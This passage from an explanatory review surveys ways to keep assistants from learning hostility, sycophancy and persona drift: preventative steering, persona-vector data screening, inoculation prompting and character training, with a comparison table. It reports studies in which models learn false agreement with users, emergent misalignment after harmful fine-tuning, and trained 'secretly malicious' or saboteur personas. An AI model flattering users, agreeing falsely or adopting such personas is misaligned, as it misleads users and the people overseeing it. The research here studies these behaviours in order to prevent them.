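Discounting trolls wouldn't have prevented the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update either. The method identifies users who disagree with the general pattern, so it wouldn't correct for flattery if most honest users like being flattered.

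### Preventing a trait from being learned

Models often learn something unwanted along with something useful from fine-tuning data. Forum answers about car repair, for example, might be accurate but condescending. Deleting them would lose the knowledge, so researchers have looked for ways to keep it without the condescension.

One remedy is preventative steering, which adds the persona vector for an unwanted trait, such as condescension, during fine-tuning to keep the model from learning that trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains that if the vector already supplies the trait, the model doesn't need to change in that direction to fit the data.

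Suppose a model sits at 2 on the condescension direction, and the repair answers fit best at 8. Ordinary fine-tuning would move the model to 8. If developers add 6 units during training, the model is already at 8, so training doesn't need to move it, and it returns to 2 when they remove the addition. They could also train normally and subtract 6 units afterwards, but they would then have to do so during every reply the model wrote. Real training is less tidy because a vector usually overlaps with other traits. A vector for condescension that also contained some frankness might stop the model from learning to be frank.

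Developers can also use persona vectors to screen data before training. They run each example through the model, measure how far the activations point along a trait's vector, and then inspect, rewrite or remove the highest-scoring examples. Yang and colleagues used a similar measurement to look for sycophancy in training data. The method can catch a flattering reply that a word list would miss because it contains no suspicious words. But it could also flag a kind reply to a bereaved person, so someone still has to decide which warm replies are a problem.

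Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors, studied sycophancy and evil, among other traits. Evil is close to hostility but not the same, since a rude person can mean well. It is also unclear how well these methods would work in a long chat. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, who adapted the persona-vector procedure, judged single continuations of 20 short prompts. Both methods require access to a model's activations, so a company that fine-tunes someone else's model through an online service usually can't use them.

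Steering can also reduce misalignment after harmful fine-tuning, though Vetter and colleagues found it hard to predict which feature would work. Their harmfully fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 17% to 28% of the time. Turning down a feature connected with megalomaniacal speeches reduced this to about 1%. But the features that were best at causing misbehaviour in a model without harmful fine-tuning often failed to stop it in a model that had been harmfully fine-tuned. The researchers measured general misalignment, so the result is only indirectly relevant to an assistant that is rude or fawning.

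### Naming the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting achieves something similar with a written instruction. Before fine-tuning, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. Two groups published the idea in the same month under the same main title.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the technique with two harmless habits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

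The persona selection model suggests a reason. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that the assistant is hostile. A hostile character would write a certain sneering reply with probability 0.5, and a polite one with probability 0.01. After training on that reply, the chance that the assistant is hostile rises to

0.05 × 0.5 / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%.

If the prompt asks for a sneer, and a polite but obedient character would write one with probability 0.4, the same reply raises the chance of a hostile character to only about 6%, because the instruction explains the reply. These numbers are invented, but Tan and colleagues similarly suggest that the instruction makes the reply less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour everywhere.

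They then tried to prevent emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. The same instruction worked for two other datasets, including one in which the assistant merely had odd tastes in art and music. An instruction about writing code that didn't mention the code's flaws had no such effect.

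Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on hostile forum replies. They took 24,000 posts and replies from r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it, choosing replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They fine-tuned a Qwen 2 base model to write such replies, with instructions such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post".

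Four of the five instructions made the model less harassing than the usual method of training normally and asking for good behaviour afterwards. The more strongly worded instructions worked better. The model's arguments also became slightly more persuasive, although the AI judge may have found polite arguments more convincing. This is the most direct evidence that developers can train on hostile forum replies and limit how much of the hostility becomes the model's default behaviour. But it comes from a small model and a brief round of fine-tuning, and the researchers' preliminary results suggest that the protection weakens as training continues.

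To study sycophancy, researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B on conversations in which a user proposed an answer to a mathematics problem and the assistant praised the user before working through it. The user was always right in these conversations, so the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" during training reduced this false agreement, including on other kinds of problem. Most of the instructions that worked also made the model slightly worse at the original problems.

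Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective. Instructions not to praise the user reduced praise but mostly failed to reduce false agreement. Flattery and false agreement are separate habits, so an instruction that targets only one may leave the other in place.

Wichers and colleagues also found that when they used the instructions with harmless Reddit replies, the model became worse at following instructions in general, perhaps because it had seen many requests for abuse followed by civil answers. In two other experiments, inoculated models were more likely to show the unwanted behaviour if a later prompt asked for it. This didn't happen with the Reddit or sycophancy models.

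Tan and colleagues similarly report that some prompts could still bring out the misalignment they had tried to prevent. Both groups mostly judged single replies. A long conversation full of insults might have the same effect as those prompts and lead an assistant that is polite by default to join in.

### Training a character

Character training specifies the whole persona a developer wants, whereas the methods above try to remove a trait. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training* and used it on small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, each with 11 personas. Some of the personas were pleasant, but others were sycophantic, sarcastic or secretly malicious.

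The researchers first wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each persona. Those for the humorous persona include "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model then answered a set of prompts while following these statements, and the small model answered the same prompts without them. The researchers used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.

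Next, the small model generated texts about itself: 10,000 replies to requests such as writing its own biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations between two copies of the same persona. In one text, a relaxed version of Llama expanded its name as "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers fine-tuned each model on its own texts, which supplied details that the ten statements had left out. The conversations were more varied than the biographies and kept the model from becoming too repetitive.

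The model changed mostly in manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one sentence. The sarcastic version also refused, but asked whether the user was planning to be the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

To measure the change without asking the models to describe themselves, the researchers gave them pairs of traits and told them to adopt one without revealing which. Another model read the replies and guessed the choice. The researchers used 25,000 such replies to calculate a rating for each trait, much like a chess rating. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards, so models from different companies ended up with much the same character.

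Maiya and colleagues also tried to break the personas with adversarial prompts. The trained characters were harder to break than characters created by a system prompt or by activation steering. This is good evidence of stability under deliberate attack. It is weaker evidence that the characters would resist the drift Lu and colleagues saw when simulated users talked about grief or AI consciousness, because those users weren't trying to break the persona. After the training, the models did about as well as before on common benchmarks.

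The evidence on sycophancy is weaker. One persona was supposed to tell hard truths for the good of humanity, and another to love all living beings and validate people's feelings. Both made Llama less arrogant, but the truth-telling persona chose sycophantic traits less often. The comparison tested which manner the models adopted when given a choice, and did not test whether they would correct a user who was wrong. Still, it suggests that a developer who asks for kindness should say in the same document that kindness includes disagreement.

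Character training will also produce whatever character a developer describes, including a flatterer or a saboteur. According to Maiya and colleagues, Anthropic bases its character training on a written constitution and OpenAI trains its models to follow a published list of desired behaviours, but neither company has disclosed its full method. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a commercial assistant's steadiness or agreeableness comes from character training.

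### The remedies compared

For comparison, the table includes some remedies applied before or outside post-training. Safety and toxicity scores appear under hostility, although they cover more than insults. Luda's relaunch is not included because it combined several remedies.

| Remedy | Hostility | Sycophancy | Persona instability | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier with changes of subject | Safe replies rose from 55% to 94% | Not tested | Not tested | Abrupt changes of subject |
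| Training the model to change the subject | Safe replies rose from 55% to 76% | Not tested | Not tested | Avoided most Reddit conversations |
| Fine-tuning on rated replies | Safe replies rose from 88% to 95% | Not tested | Small gain in staying in role, possibly chance | Slow and expensive ratings |
| Discounting trolls | Classifier errors fell from 31% to 12% | Not tested | Not tested | Failed when trolls labelled all their abuse safe |
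| Preventative steering | Not tested | Limits what fine-tuning adds | Not tested | Needs access to activations |
| Screening data with persona vectors | Not tested | Flags sycophantic examples | Not tested | May flag harmless warmth |
| Inoculation prompting | Less harassment after training on toxic Reddit replies | Less agreement with wrong answers | Not tested | Sensitive to wording, and can weaken instruction following |
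| Character training | Not tested | Weak evidence from choices between traits | Held up better against attacks | Reproduces flaws in the written character |
| Activation capping | Not tested | Better replies in a few replayed chats | Less drift in a few replayed chats | No clear loss on four benchmarks |
| Filtering pretraining text | Toxic output after harmless openings halved | Not tested | Not tested | Worse at recognising toxicity |
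| First-person reflections in pretraining | Not tested | Not tested | Values survived further training better, but no test in long chats | Millions of comments to generate |
| Restoring the earlier GPT-4o | Not tested | Flattery decreased | Not tested | Lost the update's other changes |
| Removing Grok's instructions | The July 8 behaviour stopped | Not tested | Not tested | Left the underlying model unchanged |
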